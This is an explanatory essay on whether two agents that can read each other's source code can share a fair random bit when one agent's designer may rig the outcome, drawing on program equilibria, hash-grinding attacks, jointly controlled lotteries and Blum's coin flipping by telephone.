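# Coordinating with an agent whose designer may have planned against you

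## The puzzle: two agents, two colours and an unseen designer

In a coordination game, several parties do best by making matching choices. They often disagree about which match they prefer, and people commonly settle this by tossing a coin. Tossing a coin is a problem for computer programs that can read each other's source code, because a program's "random" choice is usually a computation that a reader of the code can run in advance. The problem is worse if whoever wrote one program had already studied the other and knew how it would try to settle the disagreement.

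Mikhail Samin, a researcher in AI governance, posed this last case as a question on the forum LessWrong on 6 July 2024, under the title "Can agents coordinate on randomness without outside sources?" Two agents can read each other's code and want to share something indivisible. Both would accept a random draw, since it gives each of them half in expectation, but neither has a source of randomness that the other side cannot predict. Samin gives the example of acausal trade, in which two parties never exchange a message and each acts on a detailed simulation of the other. If the simulation includes the other party's surroundings, it also includes any dice there. Samin asks whether the agents can still produce one random bit that neither side has manipulated.

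Samin suspected that they cannot, because someone could rig the bit before the agents ever meet. Suppose each agent leaves a certain stretch of the other's code unread while the two agree on a procedure, and each can confirm from the other's code that it hasn't peeked. They then open both stretches and compute the bit from what they find there. Even if both agents follow every step honestly, a third party could have read all of the first agent's code before writing the second agent, and filled the second agent's unread stretch with whatever produces the bit they wanted.

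From here on, A is the agent whose design is under discussion, B is its counterparty, and the designer is whoever wrote B, possibly after reading A's code.

Pressed for a concrete case, Samin gave one that he called very unrealistic. Two disconnected agents, who know about each other, both simulate the same third world. The only thing they can set in it is the type of a particle that will hit a planet in a thousand years and colour its sky either green or purple. The people on the planet don't care about the colour, but they care a great deal about staying connected to the people they love. They would hate for a version of those people to live on in a separate world, which is what happens if the two simulations have different skies. One agent likes people to see more green and the other likes them to see more purple, but both also care about what the inhabitants want. So both would rather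 pick a single colour at random for both simulations than let the world split in two.

Several readers found it hard to say who was supposed to know what. They were unsure whether A's author had also been scheming, and whether the two authors had seen each other's work or even agreed on a pair of designs. Samin answered by treating the puzzle as local. You play as A, assume that A has no designer, and want to avoid exploitation even if somebody chose B's code with hostile intent. A can read all of B's code but doesn't know why B exists.

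### The colour game

Removing the planet leaves a game in which two players, A and B, each choose green or purple. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B plays green | B plays purple |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays green** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A plays purple** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Textbooks call this game the battle of the sexes, or Bach or Stravinsky. ProofWiki's *Solution to Bach or Stravinsky?* uses the same payoffs for two friends who want to attend a concert together but disagree about the composer. It lists two Nash equilibria, or pairs of choices where neither player gains by switching alone: both go to Bach, or both go to Stravinsky. In the colour game, these correspond to both choosing green and both choosing purple, and each gives one agent twice the other's payoff.

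Matching is therefore only part of the difficulty. One reply to Samin suggested that randomness might be the wrong tool, and that the agents should look for a Schelling point, an option that stands out to both without communication. A rule such as "take the colour that comes first in the alphabet" would make the agents match, but A would get 2 and B would get 1 every time, so B's designer has no reason to favour it.

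Both could accept a fair lottery, in which one random bit, seen by both, picks the colour with equal chances. Each agent then averages (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. Each also has reason to follow the lottery after seeing the bit: if it picks purple and A expects B to play purple, A gets 1 by going along and 0 by refusing. Using these averages relies on the usual assumption that a player ranks lotteries by their expected payoff, which Osborne (2004) sets out at length in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*.

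A and B have to share the bit. If each tosses its own fair coin, they both play green a quarter of the time, both play purple a quarter of the time, and mismatch and get nothing the other half. Each averages 0.75. Weighting the coins doesn't help if the agents insist on equal payoffs. If A plays green with probability p and B with probability q, their average payoffs are equal only when both-green and both-purple are equally likely, which requires p + q = 1. Each agent then averages 3p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.75, when both coins are fair.

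A common coin also beats separate coins in other games, sometimes by a wider margin. *Dicey Games*, by Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, describes a game in which a team of three and an opponent called the Devil each say "heads" or "tails" at the same moment, and the team wins only if all four agree. The team wins one time in eight if its members use separate coins, and half the time if they share one coin that the Devil can't see.

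The colour game has a third Nash equilibrium, in which both agents randomise separately. Osborne's method for matching pennies gives it, by setting each player's probabilities so that the other is indifferent between its two moves. If B plays green with probability q, A averages 2q from green and 1 − q from purple, and these are equal at q = 1/3. By the same reasoning, A plays green with probability 2/3. The agents then mismatch five times in nine on average, and each averages 2/3, which is less than either would get by giving in to the other.

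That 2/3 is also the minimax value of the game, the payoff to which one player can hold the other down. If B wants to hurt A, it can play green one time in three, and A averages 2/3 whichever colour it picks. (A punisher who had to choose one colour outright would do less damage, because A could match it and collect at least 1.)

A can guarantee itself the same amount by choosing between the colours with different probabilities from the equilibrium ones. Suppose A plays green with probability p. It averages 2p if B plays green and 1 − p if B plays purple. The smaller of these is largest at p = 1/3, where both equal 2/3, so an A that plays green one time in three can expect 2/3 whatever B does. If A instead played green two times in three, as it does in equilibrium, a hostile B could hold its average to 1/3 by always playing purple.

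This is A's payoff floor, the least it can expect against any B. The floor depends on private randomness, meaning random bits that A receives and that nobody, including the designer, can predict. B can learn from A's code that A will play green with probability 1/3, but not which colour the bits will select. Without these bits the floor drops to 0, because a powerful enough B built purely to do harm would work out A's colour from its code and play the other one.

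### Games between programs

The colour game as it stands doesn't involve reading code. The standard way to add that is a program game, in which each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and outputs a move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces the idea back at least to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lets programs randomise and assigns a default move to any program that never finishes. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) allows only programs that halt against one another. It also counts every constant program as a legal entry, meaning a program that ignores its input and always makes the same move. This second rule matters a good deal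 for Samin's puzzle.

A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term with an example from the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise.

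*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses these payoffs for the dilemma: each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0. Two copies of the program recognise each other, cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. So neither player gains by switching, and both cooperate even though the game is played only once, without reputation or the threat of later revenge.

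Under this definition, checking for an equilibrium means holding A's program fixed and searching every possible B for one that earns more. A designer who has read A's code does the same search to choose which B to build.

Tennenholtz then proved a much more general result. In any game, the players can submit programs that play an agreed pair of strategies if their texts match, and otherwise hold the deviator to its minimax value. A program equilibrium can therefore produce any payoffs that the agreed strategies can produce, as long as every player gets at least its minimax value. In the colour game, the programs play green if the texts match, which gives A 2 and B 1. If B's player submits a different program, A plays green two times in three, and B averages 2/3 whatever it does. B therefore does worse by switching, and A can't gain by switching because it already gets the highest payoff in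 the game.

But one could write the same pair of programs for purple, and it would be just as stable. The theorem gives many equilibria but no reason to choose one over another. It also doesn't cover the payoffs that Samin's agents want. Tennenholtz considers payoffs that players reach by randomising separately, and remarks in a footnote that the construction uses no mixtures of programs. The best equal split that players can reach this way in the colour game is 0.75 each. To reach 1.5 each, the two programs need a common bit, which the theorem doesn't provide.

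Matching by exact copy also has a more practical weakness. Critch points out that a single irrelevant change to the text, such as an added comment, is enough to make the program defect against a functionally identical copy of itself, and that a version written in Python would defect against one written in C++. Cooper and colleagues imagine two communities that independently arrive at slightly different versions of the program. The versions defect against each other, although both communities wanted to cooperate. Coordinating only with exact copies makes A hard for a designer to exploit, but it is of little use to A, because two agents with separate origins and different tastes in sky colour are very unlikely to have identical text.

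### Two attacks, and four things "robust" could mean

Let the designer share B's taste for purple. There are two quite different ways to get it.

The designer can rig the procedure by shaping B so that the agreed method returns purple. The unread stretch of code in Samin's scheme is an example. A and B both do what they agreed to do, so A has no grounds to complain about B's conduct, but the bit comes out purple and A receives 1 instead of the 1.5 it expected on average.

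The designer can also insist on purple by building a B that plays it whatever A does. One participant in the LessWrong discussion compared such a B to a rock with a colour painted on it, and added that the only way to coordinate with a rock is to read the paint. Here the procedure may be fair, but B ignores the result. If A gives way, the payoffs are again 1 and 2, the same as under rigging. A better coin would have prevented the rigging, but it makes no difference to a B that always plays purple.

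The two attacks are less distinct than this makes them sound. The same participant objected that B might sincerely "want" to coordinate and still be a rock in effect, if its construction guarantees the designer's colour no matter what it sees. That seems right, and it suggests judging a mechanism by the payoffs it lets the designer reach rather than by B's apparent intentions.

Samin wanted a mechanism "robust to adversarially designed counterparties". That phrase could stand for at least four things.

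1. B always matches A. Whatever the designer writes, B ends up playing the colour that A's procedure picked.
2. Nobody can rig the procedure. The bit has even chances of green and purple whatever the designer does to B. Whether B then acts on the bit is a separate matter.
3. The designer gains nothing. No B that the designer can write earns more against A than a fair partner would, and a fair partner earns 1.5. Call this the no-gain guarantee.
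4. A has a payoff floor. A can expect some minimum even against a B whose only purpose is to hurt it.

No mechanism can guarantee that B always matches A. The rules let the designer submit the rock, a constant program that always plays purple, and nothing in A's code can change its output. A's fair procedure picks green half the time, and then the colours differ. A could drop the procedure and play purple too, but then A would be matching B.

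Samin accepted the point but replied that he was not asking whether A can always coordinate. In another reply he asked for a bit that both agents know nobody has manipulated to benefit either of them, which amounts to demanding that nobody can rig the procedure. His remark that A should avoid being exploitable goes beyond this, towards the no-gain guarantee. A procedure that nobody can rig may still lack that guarantee. Suppose A and B have a perfect public coin, and A follows it except when it meets a rock, in which case A gives way. Nobody can rig the coin, but a designer who submits a purple rock still gets 2. If A instead refuses to give way and plays green against the rock, both A and the designer get 0.

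A no-gain guarantee and a payoff floor, on the other hand, are easy to achieve if nothing else is required of A. Suppose A never looks at B's code and plays green one time in three. It then averages 2/3 against everybody. The designer's best response is to play purple, for an average of 4/3, which is less than the 1.5 of a fair lottery. This A is therefore safe by both standards, but it also averages only 2/3 with a partner that would have agreed to toss a fair coin. The puzzle is hard because the same program must get 1.5 with a fair partner and have some protection against the designer.

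The amount of protection available depends on assumptions that the people discussing the puzzle did not always share, and three of them matter most. One is who moves last. Samin's designer writes B after reading A's finished code. A designer who had to finish B before A's code existed could not fit B to A's procedure, although a rock needs no such fitting. In that case, each side might try to be the first to commit to its colour.

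The available randomness also matters. Samin's agents have none that the other side can't predict. Private randomness raises A's floor from 0 to 2/3 but does not by itself give the agents a common bit. Shared randomness, meaning bits that both agents see and that neither agent nor any designer can influence or predict, supplies the fair lottery directly. Assuming it exists amounts to avoiding the question in Samin's title, and it changes nothing for the rock.

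The last is how much the designer can compute. Samin pointed out that B's creators might have run the interaction with many versions of B and kept one that produced the bit they wanted. The finished code contains no trace of the discarded versions, so A can read every line of B and find nothing wrong. A designer who lacks the computing power to run the interaction even once can't choose among versions this way. The payoff floor of 0 also depends on computation, since a B that tries to play the opposite of A's colour must be able to predict A's colour.

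## Computing the random bit from the two agents' own code

Two replies to Samin proposed ways to compute a fair bit from the texts of the two programs, which both agents already have. The result can look random and be the same for A and B, so the agents would also agree on the colour without exchanging a message.

### Hashing the two programs

One of the replies suggested a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of bits, often 256. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single character flips about half of the bits on average. With a good hash function, nobody knows a quicker way to predict the output than to run the function.

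The agents would join their source codes end to end, hash the result and use the first bit, with 0 for green and 1 for purple. Both must hash the same text, so they have to join the codes in the same order. Any program can be read as a very large whole number, and the proposal puts the program with the smaller number first. If nobody chose either program with the hash in mind, green and purple are equally likely and each agent averages 1.5.

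A designer who goes last can take A's finished code, write a B that honestly follows the procedure, and compute the hash. If the first bit is 1, B is ready. If it is 0, the designer makes a change that doesn't affect B's behaviour, such as rewording a comment, and computes the hash again. Each version has an even chance of purple, so the designer needs two versions on average. The chance that 20 versions in a row give green is 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

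Most of the gain comes from the first few tries:

| Versions the designer can try | Chance of purple | Designer's average | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 1.97 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A stronger hash function doesn't help, because the designer only has to get one bit right, which takes about two tries on average. Cryptographers want to prevent a much longer search, for a text with one particular 256-bit output, which would take around 2²⁵⁶ tries. A slower hash function doesn't help much either. If the agreed function takes a year to run, A and B each spend a year on it and the designer spends about two, or less if several machines try different versions at once.

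A could try to clean up B's text before hashing it, by deleting comments and renaming variables in a standard way. A would then be more likely to treat two opponents alike if they act alike, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* counts as an advantage of programs that simulate each other. Hashing the original text can treat such opponents differently, and the designer's search depends on this. But after the clean-up the designer could still swap two independent instructions or add a step that has no effect, and no general method can recognise every such change. Even if A could hash B's behaviour, the designer could vary what B does against an opponent that B will never meet.

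### Picking digits

The other reply started from computable numbers, such as π or √2, whose digits a program can produce to any length. Each agent picks a computable number and a position in it, and must have no reason to think the digit there is more likely to be 0 or 1. Each agent computes its own digit and uses the other's source code to work out the other's digit. The agents then XOR the two digits, check that neither agent cheated, and act on the result.

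XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. It is useful here because only one of the bits has to be fair, meaning equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose A's bit is fair and B's bit doesn't depend on it. The result is A's bit if B's bit is 0 and the opposite of A's bit if B's bit is 1, so it is fair in both cases. A therefore doesn't need B's bit to be random, as long as A's own bit is fair and whoever chose B's bit didn't know A's.

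According to the reply, B might know far more than A about the digits of various numbers, but to prevent cheating, B has to choose a digit about which it has no expectation, and A can confirm this by reading B's code. The reply also described the scheme as purely theoretical, since in practice at least one of the agents couldn't carry out the check.

Even if both agents can carry out this procedure, the designer can still get purple. This example uses early digits for simplicity, though real agents would go much further out. A's code leads it to the ninth binary digit of √2 after the point, which is 0. The designer learns this by running A, and now needs B's digit to be 1 to get purple. The first version of B picks the tenth binary digit of π after the point, which is 0, and the result is green. The designer then changes some detail that B's choice depends on. The new version picks the eleventh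 digit, which is 1, and the result is purple.

A could make its choice of digit depend on B's code. The designer would then have to rerun the whole interaction for each version of B, but would still need to try only two versions on average.

### Why reading B's code doesn't reveal the search

If A checks whether B knew its digit in advance, A would be right to conclude that it didn't. B is honest, but its designer knew the digit, and the only dishonest step was the designer's selection of this B from among its variants.

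A learns a little from the colour. Suppose 1,000 versions of B differ only in a comment, and 500 of them lead to purple. An honest designer picks each version with a probability of 1 in 1,000, while a rigging designer picks each purple version with a probability of 1 in 500. A purple result is therefore twice as likely from a rigging designer as from an honest one. If A thought the chance of rigging was 10% before seeing the colour, it should now think it is about 18%. This factor of two is the same for every purple version, so A learns nothing more about rigging by studying the code more closely.

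A can do little about this suspicion. If it refused to play purple whenever the bit came out purple, it would always play green. An honest partner that followed the bit would then mismatch with A half the time. A would average 1 with that partner instead of 1.5, and the partner would average 0.5.

### A search over commit hashes

*Nomic Game 2* (Kaufman, 2019) describes players trying this attack in a real game. In Nomic, players make moves by changing the rules. This group kept its rules as software on GitHub, a site for sharing and editing code, and the software drew a random number to decide whether someone had won. Each point a player earned was supposed to add 1 in 100,000 to their chance of winning.

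The software used an ordinary random number generator. Kaufman proposed instead deriving the number from the hash of the latest merge commit, the record of a change being accepted into the main copy of the code. He intended this as a trap, because he expected the hash to depend only on the record's contents and the current time. That would let him compute the hash for each upcoming second and merge at one that made him the winner.

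When he tested the idea, he found that GitHub adds a cryptographic signature to the merges it makes. The signature fed into the hash and he couldn't control it, so his search didn't work. In hindsight, he thinks he should have deleted the proposal. Instead, he decided it was safe and reproducible random numbers would be nice to have, and he went to bed.

The next morning he saw that another player, Chelsea Voss, had won. She had noticed that GitHub also accepts merges made on a player's own computer, which don't carry GitHub's signature. So she adjusted the timestamp of a merge to get a suitable hash, and then uploaded it. The software calculated 0.00005, which was inside her winning range.

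Kaufman had earlier proposed a rule that would always have made player number two the winner, and he was player number two. Another player noticed this in the text of the rule, and Kaufman had to change it. The rule about hashes had no such flaw, because the cheating happened later, in the choice of a timestamp. Kaufman did notice that the winning merge had no signature, which led him to what Voss had done, but A has no comparable clue about B. GitHub's signature had also blocked Kaufman's own search, because it put something into the hash that no player chose. The agents in Samin's puzzle have no equivalent of GitHub to add such a signature.

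### Taking turns

The problem may be that A contributes first and B last, in which case the agents could take turns. *The Random Number Game* (2023) analyzes such a game. Two players build a 20-digit number by taking turns choosing one digit at a time, then feed it into a deterministic random number generator, which returns a value between 0 and 1. One player wins if the value is above 0.5 and the other if it is below.

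The last player can try all ten digits and loses only if all of them are bad, which has a 1/2¹⁰ chance. The last player therefore wins about 99.9% of the time. The player before could look two moves ahead for a digit that leaves the last player with ten bad digits, but has only about a 1% chance of finding one.

Looking further ahead makes the imbalance worse. Let pᵢ be the chance that the player to move wins when i digits remain and both players can compute everything. That player loses only if each of the ten digits leaves the opponent in a winning position, so pᵢ = 1 − (pᵢ₋₁)¹⁰. If p₀ = 0.5, then p₁ ≈ 0.999 and p₂ ≈ 0.0097. With three digits left, the player to move also moves last, and loses less than once in 10²⁰ games.

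Cohen's *Purely Tactical Games* describes a version in which two players alternately add bits to a string, 64 each, and a secure hash of the string picks the winner. He chose 64 so that the early moves would have no clear meaning and the position would become clearer towards the end. The last player can only add a 0 or a 1. If the earlier moves were effectively random, that player still wins three times in four, because they lose only if both bits lose.

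Turns taken inside the programs help A even less. A's replies to B are part of A's code, which the designer has already read. However many rounds the agents go through, the designer chooses only once, picking B from far more than ten options after everything about A is settled.

When players have few options, one can offset the advantage of moving last by making the last player's winning results rarer. *The Random Number Game* finds that with two options per turn, neither player clearly comes out ahead, however long the game, if the last player wins on about 38% of the possible results instead of 50%. A could try the same with the hash by counting fewer of the possible outputs as purple. Against a designer who can try exactly 20 versions, A would count 3.4% of the outputs as purple, so that the search succeeds half the time. But an honest partner, whose maker tries only one version, would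 get purple 3.4% of the time and average 1.03. A would also have to know how many versions the designer can try.

### The general argument

The argument against all of these schemes doesn't depend on hashes or digits. Suppose A is deterministic, so it always plays the same colour against the same B, and the designer moves last. Consider every possible B that plays purple against A. There are two cases.

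- A plays purple against at least one of them. The designer submits that B and gets 2, and A gets 1.
- A plays green against all of them. Then A never matches on purple, and the most that any partner can get is 1, by playing green.

In the second case the designer gains nothing because A insists on green, but then A no longer offers anyone a fair split. So no deterministic A can both share fairly with honest partners and guarantee that a designer who moves last gains nothing.

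This shows that a suitable B exists, but not that the designer can find it. A might play purple only if B's code contains the solution to some very hard mathematical problem, which the designer might never solve. But honest partners wouldn't have the solution, so A wouldn't play purple with them either. Suppose A matches on purple with a fraction f of its honest partners. The designer can write honest partners at random and test each one against A, and will need 1/f of them on average. For a fair procedure, f is one half, so the designer needs two on average. A can make the search longer only by matching on purple with fewer of its honest partners.

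The argument would no longer apply to A if A had private randomness, but with private randomness alone the agents are back to flipping separate coins, for an average of 0.75. Lotteries in which both sides choose at the same time are meant to turn private bits into a shared one.

### Choosing a procedure as one signs a contract

The participant who had suggested the hash gave the best reply, though without claiming to have solved the puzzle. They argued that agents coordinating without communication should choose a procedure for its merits and then follow it whatever it returns. People sign contracts this way, agreeing to terms that cover many possible situations without knowing which will arise, and a party that backs out whenever the terms go against it isn't much use as a partner. Agents should likewise choose a source of pseudorandom numbers for reasons unrelated to the particular numbers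 it will produce.

Being able to run the procedure in advance is then no reason to do so. The reply compared this to a decision theory puzzle called "agent simulates predictor". A predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second, smaller prize. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor and find out whether the box is full. Suppose it does this and then takes both prizes, reasoning that the box's contents are already settled. A predictor that knows the agent reasons this way will leave the box empty, so the agent misses out on the large prize because of its extra computing power.

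The reply accepted that the agents' makers could interfere by varying irrelevant details of the code, as above, or by shaping an agent's sense of which procedure is the obvious one. The second method needs few options. If A will accept any of three well-known hash functions, either order of the two programs, and either the first or the last bit, B's maker can choose which of 12 procedures B finds natural. The chance that none of them gives purple is 1 in 4,096.

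But according to the reply, both makers can interfere, and both lose if their agents never settle on a procedure. They therefore have reason to let the agents agree on one and less reason to spend resources fighting over it, so the outcome should stay effectively random.

Whether this is right depends on when the makers act. Suppose first that each finishes its program without seeing the other's. A's maker can test as many versions of A as it likes, but the hash also depends on B's text, so while that text is unknown, every version has a 50% chance of green. A's maker can improve those odds only by guessing B's text. If it can guess the exact text one time in ten, and fits A to that guess, the chance of green rises to 55%. Either maker can prevent the other from guessing its program's text by putting some private random characters in a comment.

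With blind makers, then, the hash works well, and it even has the no-gain guarantee if A follows the bit against everybody. A's colour is green half the time and purple half the time whatever B's maker wrote. B can do no better than match it every time, for an average of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. A B that always played purple would match only half the time and average 1. (A's payoff floor is still 0, as it is for any A without private randomness.)

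Now suppose that B's maker acts last, as in the puzzle, so the situation is no longer symmetric. A's maker had no B to search against, and any advantage it somehow built into A would disappear once B's maker started trying versions of B. The shared interest in reaching agreement doesn't restrain B's maker either, because A and B still agree to use the hash, follow it, and both play purple. B's maker would risk ending up with 0 by fighting over which procedure to use, but risks nothing by searching within an accepted one.

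The comparison with the predictor also fails here. In that puzzle, the predictor foresees the agent's cleverness and leaves the box empty, so the agent ends up worse off for being clever. A can't penalize the designer for searching, because a B that came from a search looks the same as one that didn't. Following a procedure without first checking its result may be good advice for B, and B does follow it, but that gives the designer no reason not to search.

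Using the hash can still be worthwhile for A. If a fraction r of the designers A might face search for purple and the rest are honest, A averages 1.5 − r/2. Even if they all search, A gets 1, which is more than the 0.75 from separate fair coins. But each designer can raise its own average from 1.5 to 2 with a few extra computations, so there is little reason to expect r to stay small. A also can't adjust its behaviour to the designer it faces, because it doesn't know how B was written.

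## Tossing a coin by exchanging sealed choices

Hashing fails because the designer can see everything that goes into the hash before finishing B. The agents can fix this by each contributing something the other hasn't seen. Suppose A and B each write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper, seal it in an envelope and hand it over at the same moment. They then open both envelopes and XOR the bits, choosing green if the bits match and purple if they differ. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery, and usually trace it to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's work on repeated games.

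As with the XOR of two digits, the result is fair if A's bit is fair and B chose without knowing it. A can get such a bit from private randomness. *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (Solan, Solan and Solan, 2018) describes the same idea as a defence for computers. A machine XORs the outputs of several random number generators, and an attacker who controls all but one of them can't change the odds. In the colour game, purple still comes up half the time even if the designer searches through a million versions of B or makes B's bit depend on every character of A's source code.

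A does have to choose its bit with even chances. Filling the envelopes is itself a game, where A gets 2 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ, and B gets the reverse. The total is always 3, so one agent gains what the other loses. If A wrote 0 60% of the time, a B that always wrote 1 would get purple 60% of the time and average 1.6.

An A with a lopsided source can correct it before sealing anything. It tosses its coin twice, starts again if the two tosses agree, and otherwise uses the first of them, because heads-then-tails is exactly as likely as tails-then-heads. Solan and colleagues solve a harder version, where the other side sees every toss as it happens and can respond to it. Say A's coin lands heads 60% of the time and B's is meant to be fair. After each pair of tosses, the agents add a number to a running total:

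| | B's coin: heads | B's coin: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A's coin: heads** | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| **A's coin: tails** | +0.3 | −0.3 |

If B cheats by always showing heads, the total moves on average by 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0. If B always shows tails, the average is also 0. B therefore can't push the total in either direction, and after enough tosses the total's sign is as close to a fair bit as the agents want.

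### A lottery inside a contract

The envelopes produce a bit, but they don't make anyone act on it. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) puts the lottery inside a contract that also fixes what the players do afterwards. Its example is a dispute over something indivisible, the custody of a child. Each parent can insist or yield. If only one insists, that parent gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both do the same, both get 0. Each parent submits a signed contract with a sealed 1 or 2. The contract awards custody to one parent if the numbers match and to the other if they don't. A parent who picks 1 or 2 with equal chances averages 2.5 whatever number the other parent seals. The same contract in the colour game gives each agent 1.5.

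A contract of this kind is a commitment device. A player picks the device before the game, and it then chooses the player's move based on the opponent's device. Such arrangements can easily be circular. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, which no pair of prices can satisfy. They avoid the problem by letting a device respond only to the opponent's device, not to the move that device makes. Each shop's advertisement must then give a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might print. A program that reads another program's source code works in much the same way.

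Their folk theorem covers every two-player game with finitely many moves. For each game, they construct a single set of devices whose equilibria yield every pair of average payoffs that the players could reach with a shared random signal, as long as each player gets at least the minimax value. Using a device is voluntary, because a player can always choose one that makes a fixed move.

In the proof, each device specifies a plan (a list of outcomes with their probabilities), a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If both devices specify the same plan, the players add their two numbers, drop the whole-number part, and use what is left to select an outcome. If the plans differ, both players make their fallback moves.

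In the colour game, the plan is for both agents to play green if the result is below 0.5 and purple otherwise, which gives each colour a probability of one half. If A draws 0.3 and B submits 0.9, the sum is 1.2, the remainder is 0.2, and both play green. As long as A's number is uniformly random, so is the remainder, and B's number can't change the odds. If B names a different plan, A plays a fallback colour it drew in advance, with a 2/3 chance of green, which holds B to its minimax value, an average payoff of 2/3.

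Under Tennenholtz's theorem about program equilibria, by contrast, players who split the payoff equally can get at most 0.75 each. Kalai and colleagues show the same kind of gap in a game of their own, where two equally treated players get at most 3⅛ each under his theorem and 5 each under theirs. Tennenholtz has each player submit one definite program, whereas Kalai and colleagues let a player randomise over what to submit, so that the submitted device already contains the player's private contribution to the lottery.

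A can do slightly better than the proof requires. If its fallback is to play green with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2, A also guarantees itself a payoff of at least 2/3, the best possible floor, against any B that rejects the plan. Such a B still earns less than a fair partner would, so the no-gain guarantee holds, and A still has a fair lottery with willing partners.

That is what Samin wants, but the model relies on several assumptions that don't hold in his puzzle. In the model, the players submit their devices simultaneously, whereas Samin's designer reads A before writing B. If A's code already contains its number, the designer can pick a number for B that brings the remainder above 0.5. To prevent this, A would have to draw its number after the designer finishes B, and B would have to fix its own number before learning A's.

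The model also hides from A some of what a program could read. A device can tell that the opponent has chosen a fixed move, but not which move it is. In the earlier terms, A can see that B is a rock but can't see the paint, so it can't give way to a purple rock in particular. A program that reads source code could do so, and a designer may count on that.

Finally, the players have to pick the same plan out of infinitely many. Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine two parties signing the same contract without talking, though they think a little non-binding talk would usually be enough. The colour game needs only a simple plan in which each player picks one of two numbers, but two agents who have never communicated might still disagree about whether a match means green or purple.

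### Blum's coin toss by telephone

Agents that can exchange messages but can't hand over envelopes at the same moment need a way to seal a choice in a message. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, showed how to do this with the example of Alice and Bob, who have just divorced, live in different cities and need to decide who gets the car. Bob doesn't want to call heads over the phone and then have Alice tell him that the coin, which he can't see, came up tails.

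The toss has three steps.

1. Commit. Alice picks a secret number x, applies a publicly known function to it, and sends Bob the result.
2. Reply. Bob guesses which of two kinds of number x is, for instance odd or even.
3. Reveal. Alice sends x. Bob applies the function himself and checks that the result matches what she sent at the start. If it does, he wins if he guessed correctly and loses if he didn't.

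The function has to be hiding, so that Bob can't tell from Alice's first message which kind of number she picked. It also has to be binding, so that Alice can't wait for Bob's guess and then produce a number of the other kind that fits the same message.

Blum's function squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by n. Bob makes n by multiplying two large primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends it to Alice. She applies the function to x and sends him the result. For example, if n is 7 × 11 = 77 and x is 10, then x² is 100 and Alice sends 23. The numbers below 77 whose squares leave a remainder of 23 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. The Jacobi symbol, a quantity anyone can compute quickly, is +1 for 10 and 67 and −1 for 32 and 45. Bob has to guess the sign for Alice's number. Even if he finds all four candidates, two have each sign, so no amount of computing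 gives him better than even odds.

To cheat, Alice would need a number of the other sign, such as 45. But anyone who knows both 10 and 45 can factor n, because their difference, 35, shares the factor 7 with 77. With a large enough n, finding such a number is as hard as factoring. Blum proposed 80-digit primes, but computers can now factor their products, so a modern version would use longer primes.

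Bob could also cheat by sending an n of the wrong form, for which all the candidates have the same sign, so Alice tests n first. Bob sends her 80 squares, and for each one she asks at random for a root with sign +1 or −1. If n is bad, he has a one in two chance of being able to answer each request, so his chance of answering all 80 is about 1 in 2⁸⁰.

Kalai and colleagues mention a variant that fits their contracts. A player openly submits a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and the choice between two and three is the sealed bit. In practice, nobody else can tell how many primes were used, but the player can prove it later by listing the factors.

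### What readable code does to the seal

Blum assumed that Alice and Bob each have a true random number generator. If A has no private randomness, it must compute x from its own code, and anyone with the code can repeat the computation. The designer runs A, finds that x will be 10, and writes a B that answers "+1" or "−1", whichever gives purple. The function still hides x in the cryptographer's sense, since nobody could recover x from the number 23, but the designer already has x from running A.

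Letting B commit first doesn't help this A, because about half of the possible commitments lead to purple and the designer can search for one of them.

If A has a true random source, the seal works as long as the designer can read A's code but not the bits A draws while running. If B can inspect A's memory, or is simulating A together with the dice on A's table, as in Samin's example of acausal trade, B can see the bit as soon as A draws it. The agents also need a way to send messages, because reading A's source code doesn't tell B what A has just drawn, but partners in acausal trade never exchange messages.

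If nothing is hidden, no design of the exchange can make the toss fair. *Computational Hardness of Optimal Fair Computation* notes that one of the two parties can then force the result with certainty, as in a two-player zero-sum game. The proof works backwards from the end of the exchange.

We can analyse any procedure in which A and B take turns sending messages, with a fixed limit on the number of messages and finitely many choices for each, including silence. The complete record of messages determines the colour. We label every possible position in the exchange, starting with the finished ones.

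- A finished exchange gets the colour that it produces.
- If it is A's turn, label the position green if at least one of A's messages leads to a green position. Otherwise label it purple.
- If it is B's turn, label the position purple if at least one of B's messages leads to a purple position. Otherwise label it green.

Every position gets a label in this way, including the opening one. If the opening position is green, A can force the exchange to end in green, because A always has a message that keeps the label green and B has none that changes it. If it is purple, B can force purple in the same way.

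When the agents just announce bits and XOR them, the last to speak controls the result. Under a different rule, where the result is purple only if both agents say 1, the first to speak can rule out purple by saying 0. Adding rounds can change which agent has control, but at least one always will.

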